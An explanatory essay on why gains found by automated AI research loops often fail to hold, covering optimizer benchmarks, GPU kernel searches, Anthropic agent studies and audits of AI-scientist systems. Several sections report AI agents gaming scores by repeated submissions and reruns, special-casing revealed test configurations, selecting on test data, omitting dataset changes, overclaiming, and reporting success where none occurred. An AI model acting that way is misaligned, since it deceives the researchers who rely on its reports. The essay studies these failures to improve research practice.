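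None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. Much of the advantage in earlier papers came from weak baselines. Several papers had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Neither luck nor failed transfer explains this part of the lost speedup. A badly tuned baseline favors the new optimizer however many seeds the developer runs.

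The remaining advantage shrank as the models grew. The best alternatives to AdamW were up to 1.4 times as fast at 130 million parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved the average benchmark score. With the most training text, the 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.15% with AdamW and 66.98% with Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues also fitted curves to 16 runs, which predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 1.2 billion.

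The length of training also mattered. Muon was best with 20 to 80 tokens (fragments of text) per parameter, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at about 160. The ranking could also change within a run, because some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off, and the loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls near the end. An agent that compares optimizers in short runs may therefore pick the wrong one for a long run, even if it repeats each short run with a hundred seeds.

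In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for the shrinking gains. They suspect that earlier studies used settings that didn't suit the larger models. They tuned AdamW, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on a model with 190 million parameters. For larger models, they adjusted the learning rate by a theoretical rule and lowered the weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, in proportion to the network's width. With these adjustments, the three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. Without them, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters.

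Slightly wrong settings can hide a large speedup because loss falls slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. By the same estimate, a change that makes training 1.4 times as fast lowers the final loss by only about 1.7%.

It isn't clear which study is right about larger models. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted the best settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models and checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have had worse settings in their largest runs. Qiu and colleagues used much smaller batches, which they expect to understate the gains, and their main comparison covered only one ratio of text to model size. Some developers have used Muon for much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but a successful large run doesn't show how much slower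 AdamW would have been.

A change that an automated researcher found on a small model can fail on a larger one because it still uses the small model's settings. The developer should retune those settings before rejecting the change. Retuning takes more runs on the larger model, and the baseline needs equally careful tuning, or the comparison will favor the change.

### Faster programs that are slow elsewhere

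Noise in training results makes it hard to tell a failed transfer from a false positive, but computer programs can be timed precisely. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied kernels, small programs that each do one calculation on a GPU. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rewrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. A loop timed each version on a few configurations, such as particular grid sizes, and kept it if it did better. After each search, Gallego timed the final kernel on one configuration the loop had not measured.

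In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. The gain carried over to the new configuration in 37 of these searches. In the other 16 (30%), ten kernels were slower than the original on the new configuration, two gave wrong results, and four ran at about the same speed.

These were mostly failed transfers rather than false positives. The smallest of the 16 original speedups was 9%, while repeated timings varied by less than 1% on tasks limited by computing speed. Gallego traced each failure to a cause:

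- Nine kernels favored the measured configurations. In one task, the polynomials in every measured case had degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for that degree and made the kernel 8.14 times as fast. With degree 3, it ran at 0.90 times its original speed.
- Three used a strategy that suited the measured data or sizes. One handled evenly spread data well but lost nearly all of its advantage when a few values became very common.
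- Two contained errors in code that the search had never run.
- Two had no room to improve. In one of them, the original kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the new configuration.

An improvement can fail to transfer even when nothing is wrong with it. For example, a training change that fixes a problem in small models will do nothing for a large model that never had the problem.

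Someone who read the code could have spotted the special path for degree 2, but some failures show no such sign in the code. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine and made the kernel 2.10 times as fast in the measured mode, where each thread contained three copies of the routine. Another mode needed 15 copies, which used up the GPU's fastest storage, and the kernel ran at about a third of its original speed. The model had never mentioned that mode in its reasoning.

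The true rate may be higher than 30%, because the descriptions of three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Four kernels had separate code for it and passed the test. When Gallego repeated these searches with the configuration hidden, the special code disappeared, and in one case the speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 times the original to 0.68. Developers should therefore keep the agent from learning which benchmark they will use to test a recipe. Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once, on one type of chip, so the exact rate is uncertain. When he repeated three of the searches, one of the original speedups didn't recur.

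### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic in April 2026, tested an automated loop's ideas on both new tasks and a production model. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision. They had to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, many of them wrong, so that it did as well as if all the labels had been correct. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it matches a model trained on correct labels.

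The agents worked mainly on predicting which of two chat replies people would prefer. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

Part of that score probably comes from selection. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score each time. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The agents also found other ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Limiting submissions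 prevented this only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tested two of the agents' ideas on math and coding tasks that asked the models to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best idea worked on both, recovering 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary. The second idea worked on math but failed on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much worse for code. Since the best idea also worked on tasks the search hadn't used, luck is unlikely to explain most of its lead over the human-tuned methods. Two ideas are too few to estimate how often such methods transfer.

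The production trial used a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting, not the one that had recovered 0.97. The method prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two replies, using several prompts and both orders, and records how strongly the model prefers one. It then estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them. The researchers tried this on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems and data on helpful replies. Their best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

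They found that the untrained model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. If the model barely prefers one reply, the corrected label stays close to the teacher's, so training on it changes little. They suspect they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, since they had the model answer only with a single letter, A or B, instead of letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply. But they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit the structure of particular datasets and models.

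The gain of 0.5 points in the production trial was within the noise, so it is compatible with no effect or with a small useful one. The Decoder's headline said the results had "vanished in production", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system together, so its results can't be used to tell which of them mattered. Still, a large gain in the small setting did not guarantee a clear gain in production.

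A small proxy can also reject good ideas. Reinforcement learning and learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues think both might work on more capable ones. In the formula, a good idea that fails on the proxy has a negative proxy-specific part, so running more seeds would only make the developer more confident in rejecting it.

### A study in which the gains held

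Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), had better results. It used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods that each had about 30 minutes on one GPU.

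The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents never saw the test questions. They knew that one further benchmark would be a hidden test, but not which benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

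The highest-scoring method for each of the ten behaviors beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods and ran the chosen one on larger models. The gains held on these models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the original size (4.5 times for deception).

They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents situations and talks to the tested model for up to five turns, and another grades the tested model's worst behavior. The searches had not used Petri scores, so the audit was a separate test. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every behavior and conversation length, at both model sizes.

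These tests compare the winner with an untrained model, which is easier to beat than a well-tuned recipe. They show that the agents found methods that work, but they are weaker evidence that the top method was better than the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winner's score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts they confirmed, an agent reran the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts produced a reported method.

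For two behaviors, Chen and colleagues also audited methods that ranked lower on the leaderboard. The grades run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method audited | Deception | Obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The methods near the middle did about as well in the audit as the winners. The highest benchmark scores may have owed more to luck and to peculiarities of the benchmarks, or the methods may have reached the point where further training helps little. Chen and colleagues don't draw a conclusion from four methods for each behavior. In either case, a developer who had picked a method from the middle would have lost little or nothing. The method near the bottom made deception worse, although its benchmark score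 was slightly positive.

### One benchmark or several

The agents' methods transferred much worse when the search used only one benchmark. In one such search, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmark used in the search. Chen and colleagues measured this after retraining, so a lucky training run doesn't explain the result. On two other benchmarks for the same behavior, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%.

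Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 24% to 79% of the distance, depending on the team. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on three other benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

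Using several benchmarks helps for the same reason as using several seeds. If the proxy-specific parts are independent, averaging over four proxies cuts their variance from 0.16 to 0.04. The share of a perfectly measured gain that carries over then rises from 36% to

0.09/(0.09 + 0.04) = 69%.

With unlimited seeds, the winner of 1,000 tweaks would gain 0.81 units on the target instead of 0.58. Real benchmarks often share peculiarities, so the improvement is usually smaller. For instance, a change that helps only with multiple choice would raise scores on all four benchmarks if each were a set of multiple-choice questions. A developer could score each change to a training recipe on two model sizes and two kinds of text, although each additional model size takes more runs.

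Several differences between the two Anthropic studies may explain their results. The August agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, while the April agents optimized one score. The August study moved its methods to models at most 4.7 times as large, whereas the April trial moved one idea to a production model with different data. The August study also tested methods for ten behaviors, so one failure would have mattered less.

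### Searching on the large model itself

A developer can avoid much of the problem by running the search on the target, but gets far fewer tries. Chen and colleagues did this with open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, 12 agents with eight GPUs apiece used about 16,000 GPU-hours over seven days. They submitted 341 versions of the smaller model, or about 47 GPU-hours per version, compared with half an hour of training in the main experiments. Both searches improved all ten scored behaviors.

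In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the agent had optimized the audit score, the 65% is subject to the ordinary winner's curse.

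Even a search on the right model can test changes at the wrong stage of its training. Developers often train a model further after a change like this, for example with reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would last through that later training.

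## What false winners do to research carried out by many agents

A single false winner usually does little damage. An agent may remove it later, as the stronger agents in Prime Intellect's study did, or it may stay in the recipe without affecting the results. The damage can be larger when a loop accepts hundreds of changes or when many agents build on one another's results. Small errors then add up, and agents may plan new experiments around false findings.

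### How small harms add up

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes. For each one, it runs the current recipe and the changed recipe once each on fresh seeds, and keeps the change if it scores better. Every change actually makes the model 0.1 units worse, where one unit is the noise in the difference between the two runs.

A change passes if noise adds more than 0.1 units, which happens 46% of the time, so the agent accepts about 460 changes. Their measured gains average 0.76 units and total about 351. If the true effects add up, the final recipe is about 46 units worse than the original. The table repeats the calculation for other true effects.

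| True effect of each change | Changes accepted out of 1,000 | Sum of measured gains | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 540 | 451 | +54 |
| 0 | 500 | 399 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 460 | 351 | −46 |
| −0.75 | 227 | 131 | −170 |
| −2 | 23 | 8 | −46 |

The logs for +0.1 and −0.1 look much alike, although one search improved the recipe and the other damaged it. Changes that do about 0.75 units of harm cause the largest total loss, because much worse changes rarely pass and much milder ones do less damage when they pass.

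Hu and Tang describe the same decline for a loop that scores equally harmful proposals on fresh questions each round. Performance falls steadily on average, even though every accepted change has a measured gain. They compare this to slightly harmful mutations that spread through a population by chance. The decline is faster if the agent can choose among several proposals. If it could choose from four changes in each of 1,000 rounds, and each change lowered performance by 0.1 units, it would accept about 770 changes and lose about 77 units.

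A loop that compares new scores with a stored score, as autoresearch does, is much safer in this respect, because almost no change can beat a lucky stored score. It would accept fewer than seven of the 1,000 changes on average and lose less than one unit in total. The steady decline mainly affects loops that rerun the incumbent, or draw new test questions, without requiring a change to win by a minimum margin.

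### Comparing the logged gains with the whole stack

A developer can detect this kind of decline by adding up the logged gains and comparing the sum with the measured gain of the whole stack. To measure that gain, the developer runs the original and final recipes on fresh seeds, and preferably on new data. In the example with −0.1 units, one run of each recipe is enough, because the logged gains add up to 351 units and the runs will show a loss of about 46, give or take one or two.

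A smaller gap is harder to interpret. Two changes that fix the same problem may each help alone but add little together, so the sum of their gains can be too high even if both measurements were accurate. If the loop used stored scores, the logged gains always add up to the last score minus the first. Rerunning the first and last recipes still gives a fair estimate of the total gain, but only the luck in those two scores can make it differ from the sum. Karpathy's test of 20 stacked changes was a partial version of this check. It measured the whole stack in hours of training time, which can't be compared directly with a sum of gains in loss.

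If the stack falls short, the developer can remove its parts one at a time and see whether the recipe improves. This works well when a few parts have large effects, but badly when 460 parts each do 0.1 units of harm. If the developer drops each part whenever one fresh comparison favors dropping it, about 212 of the 460 will remain and together do about 21 units of harm. Reliably detecting the harm from one such part would take about 620 pairs of runs.

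Removing parts in groups takes fewer comparisons than removing them one at a time. With ten groups of 46 parts, each group would do 4.6 units of harm, which a single comparison will almost always detect. The developer can then split a group if it might also contain something useful.

### How a false result spreads through shared records

Agents that share a log or a forum can save one another a lot of work, but the shared record can mislead them if they post only successes. Suppose 100 agents each try the same useless change once, against a well-measured baseline, and post the result only if the gain is above 2 units of single-run noise. There is a 90% chance that at least one agent posts a success, and the posted gains average 2.4 units. Readers can't see the 97 or 98 failures. If all 100 agents had logged their results, the average would almost certainly be within 0.3 units of zero, which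 would be strong evidence that the change is useless.

Repetition can make such a result look better supported than it is. If ten agents adopt the change and mention it in their own posts, the forum contains eleven reports based on one test. Each report should therefore identify the runs it is based on. A false result may also lead other agents to test variations of the useless change, and each variation is another chance to get a lucky score.

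The closest evidence on this kind of spread comes from agents that write notes for themselves. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three sets of web-browsing tasks. After each task, a language model (GPT-5-mini) wrote down lessons for later tasks. Ye and colleagues told the model whether the agent had actually succeeded, which removed a source of error that agents would face in normal use.

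Some of the notes were still wrong. The agent could act only through a web browser, but the model that wrote the notes lacked this information and often recommended programming interfaces that the agent couldn't use. Ambiguous tasks also led to misunderstandings, which carried over to later tasks through the notes.

With the WebArena tasks in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, performance fell by 4.5 points. Clearer instructions and more feedback recovered 31% of the loss.

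Results also became less repeatable. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and the standard deviation was larger with notes than without in 17 of 24 comparisons and smaller in five. With ReasoningBank, the gap between the best and worst runs on tasks involving the software site GitLab grew from 4.4 to 7.8 points. Three runs are too few to say much about any one comparison, but the overall pattern is plausible because an early accident changes the notes, which then affect every later task.

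An agent can delete bad notes only if it can tell which ones are bad. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues study agents that use a language model to score their stored experiences. The model gives some failures high scores, and the agents then prefer to reuse them. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* finds that an agent can still remove bad skills when its grader errs equally in both directions. But if the grader passes too many failures, then above a certain error rate the agent can no longer remove bad skills, even with more data. Average performance sometimes stays the same, so the developer may not notice.

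The agents in these studies reuse their own records. Errors could spread faster among agents that read one another's notes, or more slowly if a second agent is more likely than the first to catch them.

### Selective reporting by two AI-scientist systems

Agents that write papers also choose which experiments to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write up the results, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It used a task invented for the study, which the underlying models could not have seen in training. The systems had to build a program that learns a hidden rule about rows of colored shapes, for example that a row must have exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

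To test for selective reporting, Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects, each with five candidate experiments whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then made a second version of each set of candidates with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. They had the system choose the best candidate ten times for each version. The table shows how often it chose each one.

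| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

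With the test scores reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation results almost half the time. The reversal would have made no difference if the system had ignored the test scores. Because it used them to choose, the test score it reports for the chosen candidate is subject to the winner's curse.

A careful researcher could reasonably distrust a method with a good validation score and a poor test score, but after using the test data to choose, they would need new data to report a fair result. The experiment shows that the systems use test scores to choose methods, but because the reversed scores are an extreme case, it doesn't show how much this inflates the results in a typical paper.

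Luo and colleagues' other tests had mixed results. In one, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so a method that used the full data honestly should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported at least 97% in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had used a smaller dataset or made up its own, which the finished papers sometimes didn't mention. It had not looked at the test answers. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that either system chose metrics because they made its results look better. But when they showed The AI Scientist v2 the best earlier score on each benchmark, it chose benchmarks from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47% of the time, up from 18%.

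Both systems are from 2025, and newer agents might do better. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which covers eight models and 100 research tasks, suggests that the problem remains common. It counts 625 cases of overclaiming and 484 in which the report did not match the log of the agent's actions. If each model attempted each task once, these counts would represent about 78% and 60% of the reports.

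### Audits of self-improving agents

False progress can also occur without selective reporting. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model seems to improve without further training. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own answers and ran the same tests on a copy they had not trained.

Researchers often count the problems that a model has learned or forgotten. With one answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to learn six of 200 math problems and forget nine between two tests. Most such changes occur because servers process many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. When Xu and colleagues sent requests one at a time, the number of problems whose result changed fell from 16 to 4.

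Another statistic counts problems that a model never solved in 128 attempts before training but solved at least once in 128 attempts afterward. The untrained copy "gained" seven of 25 such problems. If it solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average, it has a 65% chance of failing all of the first 128 attempts and a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

Xu and colleagues first judged the stricter rule, which required two successes, by a single comparison in which it happened to remove all seven false gains. They then compared 110 pairs of tests of the untrained model and found that the rule still gave a false gain rate of 5.8%.

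They finally pooled 11 tests of the untrained model into one baseline and corrected for multiple comparisons. In this analysis, training on a stronger model's answers improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while three forms of self-training improved results on at most two. The controls also confirmed that self-training did some harm, because the model did worse on 88 to 106 of 1,163 problems, and noise alone would account for only about 8. Most of the controls were cheap, and the most expensive, training with at least three seeds, cost $282.

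Some apparent progress comes simply from making more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that revise their own harness, meaning the instructions, tools and control code around a language model. It compared five rounds of revision with five separate attempts at each task using the original harness, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives success rates averaged over three models.

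| Method | Without access to the tests | With tests, one attempt | With tests, at least one success in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Original harness, best of five attempts | 72.3% | – | 82.0% |
| Revised harness | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |

Revising the harness did no better than trying five times with the old one. The small drop from 68.2% to 67.4% is not good evidence that the revisions did harm, because the original harness's score varied by more than that between two sets of runs with GPT-5.4 mini (59.4% and 56.9%). On long games, however, agents that revised their harness for each game scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3 and 11% higher on EdgeBench than agents that spent the same budget improving their play with a fixed harness.

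Few published studies include all of these controls. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. Ninety describe their system as recursively self-improving, meaning that its improvements should help it make further ones.

| What the study reports | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 60% |
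| A comparison with another method at an equal budget | 37% |
| At least two separate runs of the whole loop, each with its own audit | 22% |
| A control with useless or missing feedback | 19% |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% |

The true figures may be lower, because a language model did most of the initial coding and was too generous in places. In a random sample of 22 of these studies that people also coded, only 45% used tasks that weren't used in selection, and 14% audited at least two runs. A result that lacks a control may still be true, but readers can't tell whether it is a repeatable gain or one lucky run.

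### Do agents make false findings more common?

The case against agents is that they make many more attempts than people do, and that one system often runs the experiments, chooses the best and writes the summary. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none passed verification. Better software tests would not be enough to prevent this, because a program can calculate a metric correctly on the wrong part of the data and still pass its tests, as *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (2026) points out.

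A program can record every run an agent makes, including those the agent never mentions. Human researchers rarely keep such complete records. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find faults in AI-written research, using sets in which half the projects had the fault. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

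Full records help a reviewer but are far from sufficient. The reviewer who had them caught 67% of the projects with selective reporting and wrongly accused 27% of the others. If one project in ten had this fault, almost four in five accusations would be false. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults themselves, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Agents can also choose their analysis before they see the results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five papers that agents drafted. In one project, the agent had planned controls with scrambled data and different random seeds, and had set a rule for when to qualify its main claim. The controls changed the result as much as the real data did, but the agent ignored the rule in the draft's abstract. Another abstract led with the largest of four estimates.

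A reviewer built into the system reran the code for all five drafts and got the same numbers, because the errors were in the interpretation. It found them by comparing the drafts with the written plans, which helped only because the reviewer checked whether the agents had followed them. The agents accepted all 40 of its criticisms at least in part, and the first paper now states that the agent had not established the effect.

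Replication may also become much cheaper. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), agents ran the unmodified original code behind published papers and, in one case, found that the paper stated a setting its code did not use. Human research also needs more of this checking. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models fully reproduced none of those whose code ran.

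The second check should be as independent as possible. *ARIS* (2026) describes a research system that recommends a reviewer from a different model family and starts the review in a new conversation so that earlier discussion doesn't influence it. This should reduce shared mistakes, although Chen, Zhu and Zheng warn that models from different families can have the same biases.

The evidence for selective reporting is currently stronger than the evidence that agents will correct it. Agents have overclaimed in several studies, while the best example of a successful correction involves only five drafts. But an outside program that logs every run and compares each report with the plan would address much of the problem, even if the agents became no more honest.

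### Measuring how fast research is going

A developer might measure an agent's research speed by counting the improvements it finds, but this count can be high even if nothing useful has happened. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a robotics study in which accepted changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its task.

The number of reported improvements also depends heavily on the acceptance rule. A lab that starts rerunning the incumbent for every comparison, but requires no margin, could report many more improvements even if its ideas are no better. It could estimate how many are spurious by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that can't help.

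Better methods can make research look slower. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs, the plan that reran the best 40 tweaks tested 40% fewer ideas than the other plan and reported less than half the gain, but its winner's true gain was 72% higher.

Confirmation runs use the same GPUs as new ideas, so they limit how fast research can go. Suppose an agent tests 100 changes in a night and keeps three, roughly the rate in Karpathy's two-day run. If each change really gains half a unit, the agent needs about 50 runs of each new recipe and 50 of the incumbent to have an 80% chance of confirming each one in a 5% test. That is 200 runs, or two more nights. The agent logs three improvements per night of screening, but can confirm at most about one per night on average once the confirmation nights are counted.

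To change this, the lab would need more compute, less noisy scores or better guesses about which changes to test, not an agent that thinks of ideas faster. It could also test the three changes together. That would take only about 12 runs if their gains add up, but it would not show which of them help.

Some developers make the stronger claim that their agents are getting better at research itself. Rising gains alone can't establish this, because the system an agent is working on may have become easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend testing the old and new versions of the agent from the same starting point with the same budget. In one such test, of a system called MetaRSI, the new version gained 7.2 points and the old one 4.9. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure made this comparison. Three favored the newer version, and the fourth had mixed results.
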